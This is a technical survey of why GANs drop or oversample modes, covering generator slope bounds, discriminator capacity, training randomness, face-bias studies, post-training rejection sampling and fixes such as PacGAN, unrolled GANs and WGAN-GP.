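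For equal modes with σ = 1 and centres 6 apart, the generator's slope must reach at least e^4.5, or about 90. In one dimension this slope is also enough, and the generator that achieves it maps each percentile of the input to the same percentile of the data. For centres 20 apart, the bound is e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹. If a gap contains no data, no finite slope is enough. Unequal weights lower the bound. For centres 6 apart, it is 63 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and about 6 for 0.99 and 0.01. The bound therefore doesn't explain why a GAN would lose its smallest modes first.

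A generator with a smaller slope can still reach both modes, but some of its samples have to land between them. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2023) describes a choice between covering every mode with some samples outside the data and producing only good samples while neglecting some modes. The isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the share of samples that land between the modes when the generator covers both. If the modes are centred at −10 and 10 with σ = 1, less than a millionth of the data lies between −5 and 5. A generator with slope L that divides its other samples evenly between the modes must put at least 2Φ(5/L) − 1 of its samples in that region, which is 68% for a slope of 5, 26% for 15 and 16% for 25.

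A generator needs a slope of only 1 to produce just one of the two modes. Whether dropping a mode or filling the gap gives the lower loss depends on the slope and on the loss function. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.216 for a perfect copy of one mode, and at least as much for a generator with half of its samples in the gap. Dropping a mode therefore gives the lower divergence below a slope of about 7.4. The non-saturating loss penalizes samples in empty regions much more heavily, and with the best discriminator, dropping a mode gives the lower loss up to a slope of about 150. The shape of the generator rules out the exact solution, and the choice of loss favours dropping a mode over filling the gap.

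Salmona and colleagues trained GANs on 50,000 points from two equal one-dimensional Gaussians. As they moved the Gaussians apart, the generator's slope soon fell far below the bound. With the centres at −10 and 10, the GAN left out parts of the data. These generators minimised the original GAN loss, so the non-saturating loss can't have caused this.

The researchers then limited the generator's slope directly. Spectral normalisation, which rescales a network's layers to keep its slope below 1, made the GAN concentrate on one of the two modes. Next they replaced it with a penalty that pushed the slope towards a target of 5, 15 or 25. As the slope increased, the generator began to produce both modes, but training also became more prone to mode collapse. Making the generator deeper didn't help and made training much less stable. Limiting the slope is a practical problem because several leading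 GANs, including BigGAN and StyleGAN2, do so in some way to stabilise training.

It is less clear how far this applies to real images. Issenhuth and colleagues found that each class made up between 9.2% and 10.9% of GAN samples on MNIST and between 8.3% and 11.9% on CIFAR-10, so neither GAN lost any of the ten classes. The classes were also fairly distinct. A linear classifier using features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, could separate clusters of images with 98.1% accuracy on MNIST and 93.9% on CIFAR-10. But classes that are distinct in such features may still have no empty gap between them in pixel space. Salmona and colleagues similarly suggested that the face photographs in CelebA, where GANs do well, may form a single mode, or at least modes that are not well separated.

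The number of modes also seems to matter less than the distance between them. Issenhuth and colleagues proved that a generator covering m separate modes equally must produce some minimum share of bad samples. Under their assumptions, this share grows only in proportion to the square root of log m. If it were 3.4% for 10 modes, it would be about 5.9% for 1,000. A continuous generator can thus cover many modes with a modest share of bad samples, provided it is steep enough for the distances between them.

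### Discriminators that miss a lack of variety

The generator learns about the data only through the discriminator, so it can't correct faults that the discriminator doesn't detect. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that if a generator produces only a fixed random sample of about p/ε² examples from the data, a discriminator with p parameters will measure a difference of less than ε between the generator and the data, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Showing the discriminator more real data doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

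The argument starts from a limit on how many substantially different discriminators p parameters allow. For any one of them, the average score over a large random sample is close to the average over all the data. With enough examples this holds for all of them at once, so none can separate the sample from the full data by more than a small margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning theory textbook, sets out the same result and its limits. A small measured difference may mean that the generator is close to the data or that the discriminators are too weak to detect the gap. The theorem also doesn't establish whether gradient training reaches such a solution, or whether the solution covers every mode.

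The theorem's explanation has two further limits. First, for a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, it shows that about 100 million examples are enough to fool the discriminator, but not that the 160,000 distinct faces Arora and Zhang estimated for DCGAN would be. Second, the repeated examples are a random sample of the data, so they contain every sizeable mode in roughly the right proportion. The discriminator can fail to detect a lack of variety within modes, or the absence of modes too rare to change its average score by more than ε. A missing mode with 20% of the data would usually be easy to detect.

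Experiments suggest that the discriminator's size matters. Arora and Zhang trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight different sizes and kept all other settings the same. Their estimate of the number of distinct outputs grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. They called the experiment a crude first test, and suggested that the estimate might have levelled off because other aspects of the network, such as its depth, also had to grow.

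Metz and colleagues found a much larger effect on StackedMNIST with small networks. The standard GAN produced an average of 31 of the 1,000 modes when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and 628 when it was half the generator's size. The reverse KL divergence fell from 5.99 to 2.58, where 6.91 would mean that all samples came from a single mode. Since every mode has the same weight, the first GAN missed about 97% of the data and the second about 37%, which the theorem doesn't predict. A small discriminator is probably also slower to adjust when the generator concentrates its samples on one point, so the result may depend as much on how the two networks interact during training as on what the discriminator can detect.

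### Randomness in training

In *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training*, Yazici, Foo and colleagues (2020) tested whether GANs would still drop modes if training contained almost no randomness. They took 12,800 images each from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and FFHQ. For each data set they drew 12,800 random vectors z once and reused them throughout training, so the generator had to produce only 12,800 images. They first used batches of 3,200 images, which performed about as well as using all the images at once, and then tried smaller batches.

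To measure dropping, they found the closest generated image to each of 200 training images. The table shows the average pixel difference, with pixel values between 0 and 255. Lower numbers mean the generator reproduced more of the training images.

| Batch size | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1.55 | 4.88 | 6.57 |
| 800 | 3.26 | 8.43 | 10.72 |
| 200 | 7.84 | 24.71 | 28.38 |
| 50 | 9.36 | 29.49 | 32.57 |
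| 3,200, with noise added to z | 7.15 | 32.16 | 33.90 |

With the largest batches, the closest generated images were almost indistinguishable from the training images. Every run used the non-saturating loss and alternating updates, so neither is enough on its own to cause mode dropping. Yazici and colleagues concluded that the main cause is how people optimise GANs, rather than the objective. They argue that the difference between generated and real images is at first much larger than the random variation between batches. Later the variation dominates, the discriminator responds to accidental differences, and the networks never converge.

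These generators were continuous too, but the argument about continuous generators doesn't apply to them because it concerns a generator whose inputs fill a whole Gaussian cloud. Here the inputs were 12,800 fixed random vectors with 512 entries each. With so few vectors, typically about 32 units apart, the generator can send each one to a different image without being steep anywhere, and its outputs for the inputs in between don't affect the loss. Fixing the inputs therefore removed the problem of crossing gaps along with much of the randomness.

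The last row of the table supports this reading. When the researchers added fresh noise to each z during training, with a variance of 0.5 in every entry, the generator had to produce reasonable images for many inputs around each original one. The pixel difference on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.88 to 32.16, which was worse than with a batch size of 50. The inputs stayed fixed in all four runs with smaller batches, so added noise can't explain those results, and small batches seem to be a separate cause.

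A GAN can score well on this measure by copying individual training images, but a good generator would invent new ones. A GAN could produce every class in the right proportion and still score badly. Yazici and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between avoiding mode drop and generalising beyond the training set. Their experiment shows that a GAN can memorise 12,800 images under these conditions, but a GAN that has to generate new images from new random inputs can't avoid mode drop by memorising.

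### Objects missing from generated scenes

Most of these experiments used small or artificial data sets. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), an early study of what larger GANs left out, examined generators trained on photographs of scenes. It used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to, to compare the area that each kind of object covered in real and generated images. In images from a generator trained on churches, people, cars and fences took up fewer pixels than in the training photographs.

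The researchers also looked at individual photographs. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes how they started from a real photograph and searched the generator's intermediate layers for the values that would reproduce it as closely as possible. If an object was still missing from the result, the generator probably couldn't draw it. The generator drew the scene as if the missing objects had never been there, rather than drawing them blurred or distorted.

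The study describes generators from 2019 or earlier, so it doesn't show how often later GANs leave out objects. It also concerns missing parts of images rather than missing modes, since a church without people in front of it is still a church. A loss that penalizes unconvincing samples heavily and missing ones lightly would produce this pattern, because a picture looks more fake with a badly drawn person than with no person. But a discriminator that was insensitive to small figures would have the same effect, and the study didn't vary the loss or the discriminator to find out which was responsible.

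## Why GANs oversample secondary modes

A GAN can reach every mode and still produce the modes in the wrong proportions. Model B, for example, gives weight 0.5 to a secondary mode that holds 0.2 of the data, although each of its samples is as good as a real one. The optimal discriminator scores the two modes differently because of this error. But the generator learns only from how the score changes as a sample moves, and the score is constant within each mode.

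### Flat scores inside each mode

As before, the best discriminator is D* = p/(p + q), where p is the data's density and q is the model's. Model B reproduces the shape of each mode exactly, so if f is the density within the large mode, then p = 0.8f and q = 0.5f there. The f cancels, so D* is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.615, throughout the large mode. By the same calculation, D* is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, throughout the secondary mode.

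The generator's parameters θ affect the loss only through the positions of the samples. By the chain rule, the gradient of the non-saturating loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[\left(\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\nabla_x D(x)}{D(x)}\Bigg|_{x=G(z)}\right]$$

Each sample contributes to the gradient the slope of D at its position, multiplied by how much that position changes with the parameters. With D*, the slope is zero at every sample, so the gradient is zero and model B does not change.

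The loss does depend on the proportions. The average of −log D* is 0.486 in the large mode and 1.253 in the secondary one, so moving one percentage point of the samples to the large mode would lower the loss by about 0.008. A model with an adjustable weight for each mode could lower its loss by changing those weights, but a GAN has no such parameters. In a GAN, the weight of a mode is the share of random vectors z that the generator maps into it, and training can change that share only by pushing samples across the gap between the modes.

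This derivation assumes that the modes don't overlap, that the generator has the right shape within each mode, and that the discriminator is ideal. To relax the first assumption, suppose the modes are Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres 6 apart. Halfway between them, log D* rises towards the large mode with a slope of about 0.9, but at the centre of the secondary mode the slope is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷. About one in 740 of the secondary mode's samples lies beyond the halfway point, so the correction depends on very few samples.

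A continuous generator may also put extra samples in the gap between modes, where there is almost no data. The ideal score there is close to zero and rises on both sides, which pushes each of these samples towards the nearer mode, even if that mode is already oversampled.

The same argument holds for any weights other than 0.5 and 0.5, so it doesn't explain why a GAN would oversample a small mode rather than undersample it. Part of the answer may be arithmetic. If something unrelated to the data, such as the generator's starting point, set the secondary mode's weight at random between 0 and 1, it would exceed 0.2 four times out of five. (Score matching, from which diffusion training derives, is similarly insensitive to the weights of modes that are far apart.)

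### Checks against models of GAN training

In a real generator all the samples share the same parameters, so a sample can also move because of the discriminator's slope somewhere else. Durr, Mroueh and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Dynamics of Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out this effect for very wide generators with a fixed set of N random inputs. The sample X_a moves according to

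$$\frac{dX_a}{dt} = \alpha_G\left(\frac{g_1-g_2}{N}\,\nabla D(X_a) + g_2\,\langle\nabla D(X)\rangle\right)$$

Here α_G is the learning rate, the angle brackets average over all samples, and g₁ and g₂ measure how strongly a sample responds to the slope of D at its own position and at the other samples' positions. Every term contains the slope of D at some sample, so if D is flat at all of them, the coupling can't move any sample either.

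Their simulations also show that a discriminator need not be flat during training. Like Metz and colleagues, they used eight equal Gaussians in a ring as the data. When g₂ was zero, 2,000 samples that started near the middle spread out over all eight. When g₂ was a fifth of g₁, the samples moved together from mode to mode. In other runs the samples started to one side of the centre, and they still divided evenly among the modes when the coupling was weak and the discriminator took enough steps. The discriminator's slopes must have carried samples between modes in those runs. Because all eight modes had the same weight, the experiment doesn't show whether the samples would have matched unequal weights.

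*Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (Becker, Pandit and colleagues, 2022) presents a model of GAN training. Its main variable is how far the discriminator's slope reaches. Each data point and each generated point has a fixed probability, but only the generated points can move. The discriminator responds to a point only within a certain distance of it, called the kernel width. The model assumes that the data points are much further apart than this width, so each sits in its own isolated region.

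They then proved that a region can hold the wrong share of the generated points at a stable equilibrium, so both halves of model B's error can persist. If the region has too few points, they settle stably on the data point, and nothing draws in more. If it has too many, they can't settle exactly on the data point, but they can settle a short distance away, provided there are not too many for the dimension of the space. Unlike in the flat derivation, the surplus also distorts the shape of the overfilled mode, because the generated points repel each other slightly.

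In simulations with four data points on a circle and four generated points, two generated points ended up beside the same data point when the kernel width was 0.6. Failures were most common at small widths. At very large widths the regions were no longer isolated, but the discriminator could barely distinguish nearby points and the samples oscillated. It is unclear from this model which of these cases a deep network resembles.

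A finite training set can also create false minima, which are worse than a flat stretch. The ideal GAN loss is convex when the generator can adjust probabilities directly, so it has no false minima. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (Sun, Fang and Schwing, 2020) showed that this stops being true when the generator can only move samples. With n distinct training examples, n generated samples and a discriminator that can be any continuous function, an arrangement is a strict local minimum of the loss if every sample sits on a training example and at least two sit on the same one.

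With two training examples, the loss is −0.477 when both samples sit on the same example. It rises to −0.347 when one sample moves away, and falls to its minimum of −0.693 only when that sample reaches the other example. Suppose instead that there are ten training examples, eight from the large mode and two from the secondary one, and that the generator places five samples on examples in each mode. At least two of the five samples in the secondary mode must coincide, so this version of model B is also a strict local minimum. An arrangement with the right proportions and a few duplicates is one too. The theorem therefore explains why samples get stuck, but not how many end up in each mode.

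Sun and colleagues also analysed a loss that compares each generated sample with a real one. With this loss, some path leads from any arrangement of samples to the correct solution without the loss ever rising, though the path may be flat. In the two-example case, the loss is −0.347 both when the generated samples coincide and when one has moved away, so a plateau replaces the barrier. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) adopted this loss to prevent mode dropping in a modern GAN.

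*Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) argued that the generator receives no penalty for missing modes, because a discriminator that separates real from generated images outputs nearly 1 on all real data and so scores every mode almost equally. In model B, the modes have clearly different scores, but the generator still can't use the difference.

### Class shares and repeated faces

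Image GANs get proportions wrong. In *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2017) trained five kinds of GAN, without class labels, on subsets of CelebA and LSUN (scene photographs) that had equal numbers of each class. A classifier trained on the same photographs then labelled the generated images. All five GANs produced some classes more often than others. On LSUN, the shares were fairly balanced with three classes, but with five, some classes almost disappeared.

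The imbalance persisted with longer training. In two of the GANs the dominant class changed repeatedly, consistent with the cycling described by Metz and colleagues, while in another the same classes stayed dominant throughout. Different GANs also tended to oversample the same classes, which would be unlikely if chance alone had set the shares, so some classes are probably easier to generate or to reach from the starting point. Because the classes were equal in the data, these results can't establish a preference for small modes.

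Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for oversampling on a much finer scale in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*. They used a face recognition network to measure how similar two faces are in identity. For a chosen face, they averaged its similarity to many other samples from the same generator and converted the result into a score from 0 (no similar faces) to 1 (identical faces). The face with the most near neighbours is the generator's worst "dense mode".

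For StyleGAN trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity photographs, the worst dense mode scored 0.62, compared with 0.35 for a randomly chosen face. The 80 nearest neighbours of the dense face looked almost identical to it. For StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, the worst score was 0.64. FFHQ has 70,000 photographs and no repeated people, so a person who keeps reappearing is a clear case of the generator oversampling a tiny mode. Generators of cars also had dense modes.

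Wu and colleagues checked the score on a training set in which they had repeated three faces 1,000 times each. The worst score rose from 0.59 to 0.81, while FID hardly moved, from 15.36 to 15.93. They then tried to find the cause of the dense modes:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Training set balanced by gender, race and identity | Worst score 0.62, against 0.67 on CelebA-HQ and 0.64 on FFHQ |
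| Ten runs with different random seeds | Average score stayed at about 0.43 |
| Longer training | Average score fell from 0.51 to 0.43 |
| Four image resolutions, from 128 to 1,024 pixels | Worst score 0.63–0.65 for StyleGAN, 0.74–0.78 for the older PGGAN |

They concluded that none of these factors causes dense modes, and did not identify the cause. Some of the factors seem to affect severity, since longer training lowered the average and PGGAN scored worse than StyleGAN at every resolution. The method deliberately uses no training data, so it can't measure how much more often a dense face appears than it should.

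### Two studies of imbalanced faces

Two studies of face images reached opposite conclusions about whether GANs make an existing imbalance worse. In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained GANs on 17,245 small portraits of engineering professors at American universities, most of them white men. Paid annotators labelled 50 real photographs and 150 generated faces per GAN. The share of faces labelled non-white fell from 24% in the real sample to 11.3% for ProGAN (the same model as PGGAN) and 1.3% for DCGAN. For DCGAN, the share labelled mostly feminine fell from 20% to 6.7%.

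With only fifty photographs, a measured 24% is compatible with a true share of about 12% to 36%. Sampling error that large can't explain DCGAN's 1.3%, but the evidence against ProGAN is weaker. Jain and colleagues repeated the gender test with a commercial classifier and 5,000 images from each source. The share of women was 16.5% in the real photographs, 11.8% for DCGAN, about 14.8% for ProGAN, and 3.9% for AdaGAN, a variant designed to prevent mode collapse. AdaGAN's images were so poor that the classifier often couldn't assign a gender.

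In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a later GAN, on sets of 12,000 faces that were 80% Black and 20% white, evenly split, or 20% Black and 80% white. They also tested a model trained on FFHQ. Annotators labelled the perceived race of the faces in 1,000 images from each model. In every case, the share in the training data lay within the 95% confidence interval around the generated share. For a 20% share of 1,000 images, that interval extends about 2.5 points each way, so only small shifts would go undetected.

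The proportions changed when Maluleke and colleagues applied truncation, which is commonly used to get better-looking images by moving the generator's internal inputs towards their average. At a truncation level of 0.5, the share of Black faces generated by the FFHQ model fell from 4% to zero. In the model trained mostly on Black faces, truncation increased the Black majority. A GAN that has learned the right proportions can therefore still produce the wrong proportions if its user applies truncation when sampling.

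The two studies used different data and different GANs, and the measured errors generally shrink from DCGAN to ProGAN to StyleGAN2-ADA, so the design and training of the GAN probably explain much of the disagreement. Under the flat-score argument, faces should also cause less trouble than separate modes, because they vary gradually and many samples lie between any two groups, where the discriminator's slope can act on them. In both studies, the minority lost share when the proportions shifted. The evidence that GANs overproduce small modes comes mainly from repeated identities, not from social groups.

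### Correcting the shares after training

The scores that are no use to the generator as slopes are useful as numbers. The ratio D*/(1 − D*) equals p/q, the factor by which the model underproduces or overproduces each point. Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, use it to discard samples from a finished generator. If M is the largest value of the ratio, the method keeps a sample with probability (p/q)/M. For 1,000 samples from model B, this gives:

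| | Large mode | Secondary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Samples generated | 500 | 500 |
| Ratio D*/(1 − D*) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of keeping a sample | 1 | 0.25 |
| Expected samples kept | 500 | 125 |
| Share of those kept | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The choice must be random, because a filter that discarded every sample with a score below ½ would remove the whole secondary mode and turn model B into model A.

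With real images the ratios are only estimates, and the largest can be so high that almost every sample is rejected. In one test, 98.9% of samples had less than a one in 10,000 chance of acceptance. Azadi and colleagues therefore add an adjustable constant γ, which multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^(−γ). This makes the method practical but no longer exact. With γ = −1, for example, model B's secondary mode would get 32% of the samples instead of 20%.

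On a grid of 25 Gaussians, rejection raised the share of samples close to a mode from 70% to 90%, and the GAN covered an average of 24.8 modes with or without it. On ImageNet, rejection improved FID from 14.79 to 13.57 for the better of two GANs. The labels given to the ImageNet GANs already set the share of each class, so this result is weak evidence on whether rejection corrects proportions.

*Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses the same ratio without needing M. The method builds a chain in which each new sample from the generator replaces the current one with probability equal to the new sample's ratio divided by the current one's, capped at 1, and is otherwise rejected. For model B, a move from the secondary mode to the large one is always accepted, and the reverse move is accepted a quarter of the time. Moves in the two directions balance when the large mode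 has four times the weight of the secondary one, which again gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

A third scheme draws a pool of samples and resamples from it in proportion to the ratios. *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs* (2021) points out that these methods differ only in how they accept or reject samples. They all rely on a discriminator close to the ideal one, which *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) identifies as a weakness. The usual remedy is to train or calibrate the discriminator further after the generator is finished.

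Wu and colleagues' correction needs neither a discriminator nor the training data. In one version, they generate a million faces, find the 100 whose identity is closest to the dense mode and identify the region of random inputs that produced them. They then randomly discard new inputs from that region at a rate that brings the dense face down to the frequency of an ordinary one. For PGGAN trained on FFHQ, the worst score fell from 0.69 to 0.64 while FID barely changed, from 9.43 to 9.46. Another version, which reweights clusters of random inputs, lowered StyleGAN's worst score from 0.66 to 0.61.

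These gains are modest, and the correction pushes samples toward a uniform distribution rather than the data distribution. If one person appeared more often than others in the training set, the correction would remove that legitimate difference.

These methods only choose among samples that the generator produces, so they cannot restore a dropped mode, such as the secondary mode that Model A never produces. Azadi and colleagues therefore assume that the generator can produce everything in the data.

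A mode with a tiny share is almost as hard to recover as a missing one. If the generator gave the secondary mode a weight of one in a million, its ratio would be 200,000, and exact rejection sampling would keep about one sample in 200,000. In practice, the sampler would probably not make this correction at all, because Azadi and colleagues estimate M from 10,000 samples, and there is only a 1% chance that any of them would come from that mode.

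*Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) tries to avoid this limit by using the discriminator's gradient to move samples instead of only filtering them. Between well-separated modes, though, the discriminator's scores would still be flat, which is what left the generator's proportions wrong in the first place.

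## Training changes meant to stop mode dropping

Because reweighting can't restore a dropped mode, most attempts to stop mode dropping change the training. Researchers have changed the discriminator's input, how the generator's gradient is computed, what training requires of the real examples, and the loss. They have tested nearly all of these changes on StackedMNIST, although the number of digit combinations a GAN produces there depends heavily on the networks and training settings.

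### Giving the discriminator several samples at once

An ordinary discriminator scores each sample separately, so the generator isn't rewarded for variety. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) argued that this also keeps a collapsed generator from recovering. Once the discriminator learns that the point where the samples cluster is fake, its gradients push them elsewhere, but identical samples receive identical gradients, so they move together and never separate.

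Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, adds a layer that measures how close each sample is to the rest of its batch. The discriminator first turns sample x_i into a vector of features. The new layer multiplies this vector by a learned three-dimensional array of weights, which gives a matrix M_i, and compares each row b of that matrix with the same row for every sample in the batch:

$$o(x_i)_b = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\|M_{i,b}-M_{j,b}\|_1\right)$$

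Each term is 1 when two samples have the same row and close to 0 when the rows are far apart. In a batch of 64 identical images every sum is 64, while in a batch of very different images each is about 1. The discriminator computes the sums separately for real and generated batches and passes them to its next layer along with the original features. It still gives one score per image, but a lack of variety in the batch can now lower that score, and the gradient can push neighbouring samples apart.

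Salimans and colleagues judged minibatch discrimination mainly by eye. Human annotators could tell its MNIST digits from real ones only 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This shows that the digits were realistic but not that they were varied. In later tests on StackedMNIST by Lin and colleagues, minibatch discrimination raised the number of digit combinations generated from 79 to 264 with one pair of small networks, but lowered it from 79 to 25 with a larger DCGAN. The extra layer increased the larger network's discriminator from 4.3 million parameters to 48 million, which Lin and colleagues suspect made training unstable.

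StyleGAN uses minibatch standard deviation, a version of minibatch discrimination that takes less computation. The discriminator measures how much each of its features varies across the batch, averages the results into one number and adds that number as an extra input to a late layer, so the method needs almost no new weights. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) contrast it with their own method, citing a StackedMNIST result in which it raised the number of modes a small GAN covered from 857 to 881 and barely changed the KL divergence.

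Lin and colleagues' PacGAN is simpler still. It joins m samples, all real or all generated, into one input, and the discriminator gives the whole pack a single score. Images are stacked like extra colour channels. Only the first layer grows, so packing four images adds 14,400 parameters to the existing 4.3 million.

Packing works because a difference in variety between the data and a model is larger when packs are compared than when single samples are. Lin and colleagues analysed this using total variation. The table gives the total variation between packs of data and packs from each model for the earlier mixture, where model A drops the secondary mode and model B produces it 2.5 times too often.

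| Samples per pack | Model A: (1, 0) | Model B: (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

A pack of m real samples includes at least one from the secondary mode with probability 1 − 0.8ᵐ, and model A never produces such a pack. So its distance from the data grows quickly with m, and with packs of three or more, dropping the mode puts a model farther from the data than oversampling it does. But packing doesn't fix flat scores. When the modes don't overlap, the best packed discriminator is constant over each combination of modes, so its slope still can't move samples between modes. The benefit must come from the parts of training when the discriminator is not ideal or the samples have not yet settled into modes.

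In Lin and colleagues' tests, the larger DCGAN produced all 1,000 combinations in every one of ten runs with packing, with a KL divergence of 0.06 or 0.07, compared with 79 combinations without packing and with every other setting the same. To check whether a larger discriminator explained the gain, they also varied the width of the discriminator's hidden layers from 50 to 250 units on a grid of 25 Gaussians, which made little difference. With packs of four, the GAN found 24.8 of the 25 Gaussians on average, compared with 17.3 for the plain GAN, although the share of samples close to a Gaussian fell slightly, from 94.8% to 93.6%.

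The PacGAN paper repeated Arora and Zhang's search for duplicates on CelebA. With the smallest discriminator, every batch of 1,024 generated faces contained a near-duplicate without packing, compared with a third of batches when the discriminator judged images in packs of two.

### Accounting for the discriminator's next updates

Unrolled GANs leave the discriminator's input alone and change the generator's gradient. Before each generator update, the program makes a temporary copy of the discriminator's parameters θ_D and trains it for K steps with learning rate η:

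$$\theta_D^{0} = \theta_D, \qquad \theta_D^{k+1} = \theta_D^{k} + \eta\,\frac{\partial V(\theta_G,\theta_D^{k})}{\partial \theta_D^{k}}$$

It then updates the generator's parameters θ_G against the copy, and the discriminator in the usual way:

$$\theta_G \leftarrow \theta_G - \eta\,\frac{d V(\theta_G,\theta_D^{K})}{d\theta_G}, \qquad \theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D + \eta\,\frac{\partial V(\theta_G,\theta_D)}{\partial \theta_D}$$

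The final copy θ_D^K depends on the generator, because the generator's samples were part of its training. The generator's gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{dV(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial V(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_G} + \frac{\partial V(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

The first part of the generator's gradient is the ordinary gradient, computed against a discriminator K steps ahead. The second measures how the discriminator would respond if the generator changed. With K = 0, the method is a standard GAN. As K grows, it approaches the intended order of the game, in which the generator is trained against the best discriminator.

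The mixture with weights 0.8 and 0.2 shows why this discourages cycling. Moving every sample from the large mode to the empty secondary one looks like an improvement against the current discriminator. But once the discriminator responds optimally, the move raises the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.075 to 0.423, so the generator no longer gains from it.

Each generator update now needs K extra discriminator updates, and the program has to backpropagate through all of them. Metz and colleagues tested up to ten steps on StackedMNIST. Lin and colleagues later reran the test with packing and minibatch discrimination. In the table, the first number is the number of combinations and the second is the reverse KL divergence. The top three rows are the original results.

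| Method | Discriminator ¼ of generator's size | Discriminator ½ of generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 31 / 5.99 | 628 / 2.58 |
| Unrolled, 5 steps | 236 / 4.67 | 732 / 1.66 |
| Unrolled, 10 steps | 327 / 4.66 | 817 / 1.43 |
| Standard GAN, rerun | 79 / 5.21 | 488 / 2.24 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264 / 3.32 | 837 / 0.84 |
| PacGAN, 2 samples | 485 / 2.61 | 841 / 1.00 |
| PacGAN, 4 samples | 667 / 1.81 | 820 / 1.15 |

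Unrolling helped more with more steps, but a single step with the larger discriminator lowered the number of combinations from 628 to 524. The comparison with packing isn't quite fair, because Lin and colleagues trained for five times as long as Metz and colleagues. But longer training alone can't explain the results with the smaller discriminator, because the rerun of the standard GAN produced only 79 combinations. In another StackedMNIST test, with different networks and settings, an unrolled GAN produced 49 combinations and a plain DCGAN produced 99.

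### Making every real example reachable

The generator gets gradients only through the samples it produces, so real examples in a dropped mode don't directly affect its training. Three methods start from the real examples instead.

Mode-regularised GANs add an encoder, a network that turns a real image x into a vector of the kind the generator takes as input. The generator is trained to rebuild x from that vector. Its loss grows with the distance between x and the rebuilt image, and falls if the discriminator scores the rebuilt image as real, so each image in a dropped mode contributes to the gradient. But the generator could rebuild all of a mode's images from a tiny region of inputs that random sampling almost never reaches, and the mode would still be missing from its samples.

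VEEGAN closes this loophole in principle. It also trains a network to map images back to input vectors, but requires the vectors for real images to follow the same Gaussian distribution as the random inputs z. If they did, and the generator reversed the mapping exactly, it would turn Gaussian noise into images with each mode in the right proportion. But no continuous generator can meet both conditions exactly when the data have an empty gap between modes. Learning a reverse mapping also doesn't guarantee more modes. Adversarially Learned Inference learns one too, but it produced only 16 combinations in a test where DCGAN produced 99 and VEEGAN 150.

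Inclusive GAN needs no encoder. For each real example, the program finds the closest sample in a pool of generated ones and adjusts the generator to bring that sample closer. Training therefore moves some sample toward every real example, whatever score the discriminator gives it. The search adds computation to training. Its results also depend on the size of the pool, because a small pool may contain nothing near a rare mode, and the closest match then comes from elsewhere.

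### Wasserstein distance and a limit on the slope

Another group of fixes replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the model's samples to turn them into the data. The discriminator, which now goes by the name "critic", produces an unrestricted number C(x) instead of a probability:

$$W(\text{data},\text{model}) = \max_{\text{slope of } C\,\le\,1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[C(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[C(G(z))]$$

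Without the limit on the slope, the critic could make the difference arbitrarily large. WGAN-GP, the best-known version, enforces the limit approximately by adding a penalty of λ(‖∇C(x̂)‖ − 1)² to the critic's loss at points x̂ between real and generated samples.

Suppose the two modes of the 0.8/0.2 mixture lie on a line, 6 apart. To match the mixture, 0.3 of model B's samples have to move across the gap, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. For model A the fraction is 0.2, which gives 1.2. The Wasserstein distance therefore doesn't penalise dropping more than oversampling. Its advantage is that the critic's scores are not flat. For model B, the best critic's score rises towards the large mode with a slope of 1 everywhere, including at the centre of the secondary mode, where the ordinary discriminator's log score had a slope of about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

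Because the slope is the same for every sample, it also pushes samples already in the large mode past its centre, and later updates have to correct this. The generator therefore gets a signal that the modes' shares are wrong, but not which samples to move.

The method depends on a critic close to its optimum, so WGAN-GP usually makes five critic updates for each generator update. On CIFAR-10, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, got an FID of 27.8 for WGAN-GP with five updates, and 83.9 with one update and somewhat different optimizer settings. On StackedMNIST, Lin and colleagues trained small networks with the WGAN-GP loss, and these produced 314 digit combinations on average. Packing four samples together for the discriminator raised the average to 966.

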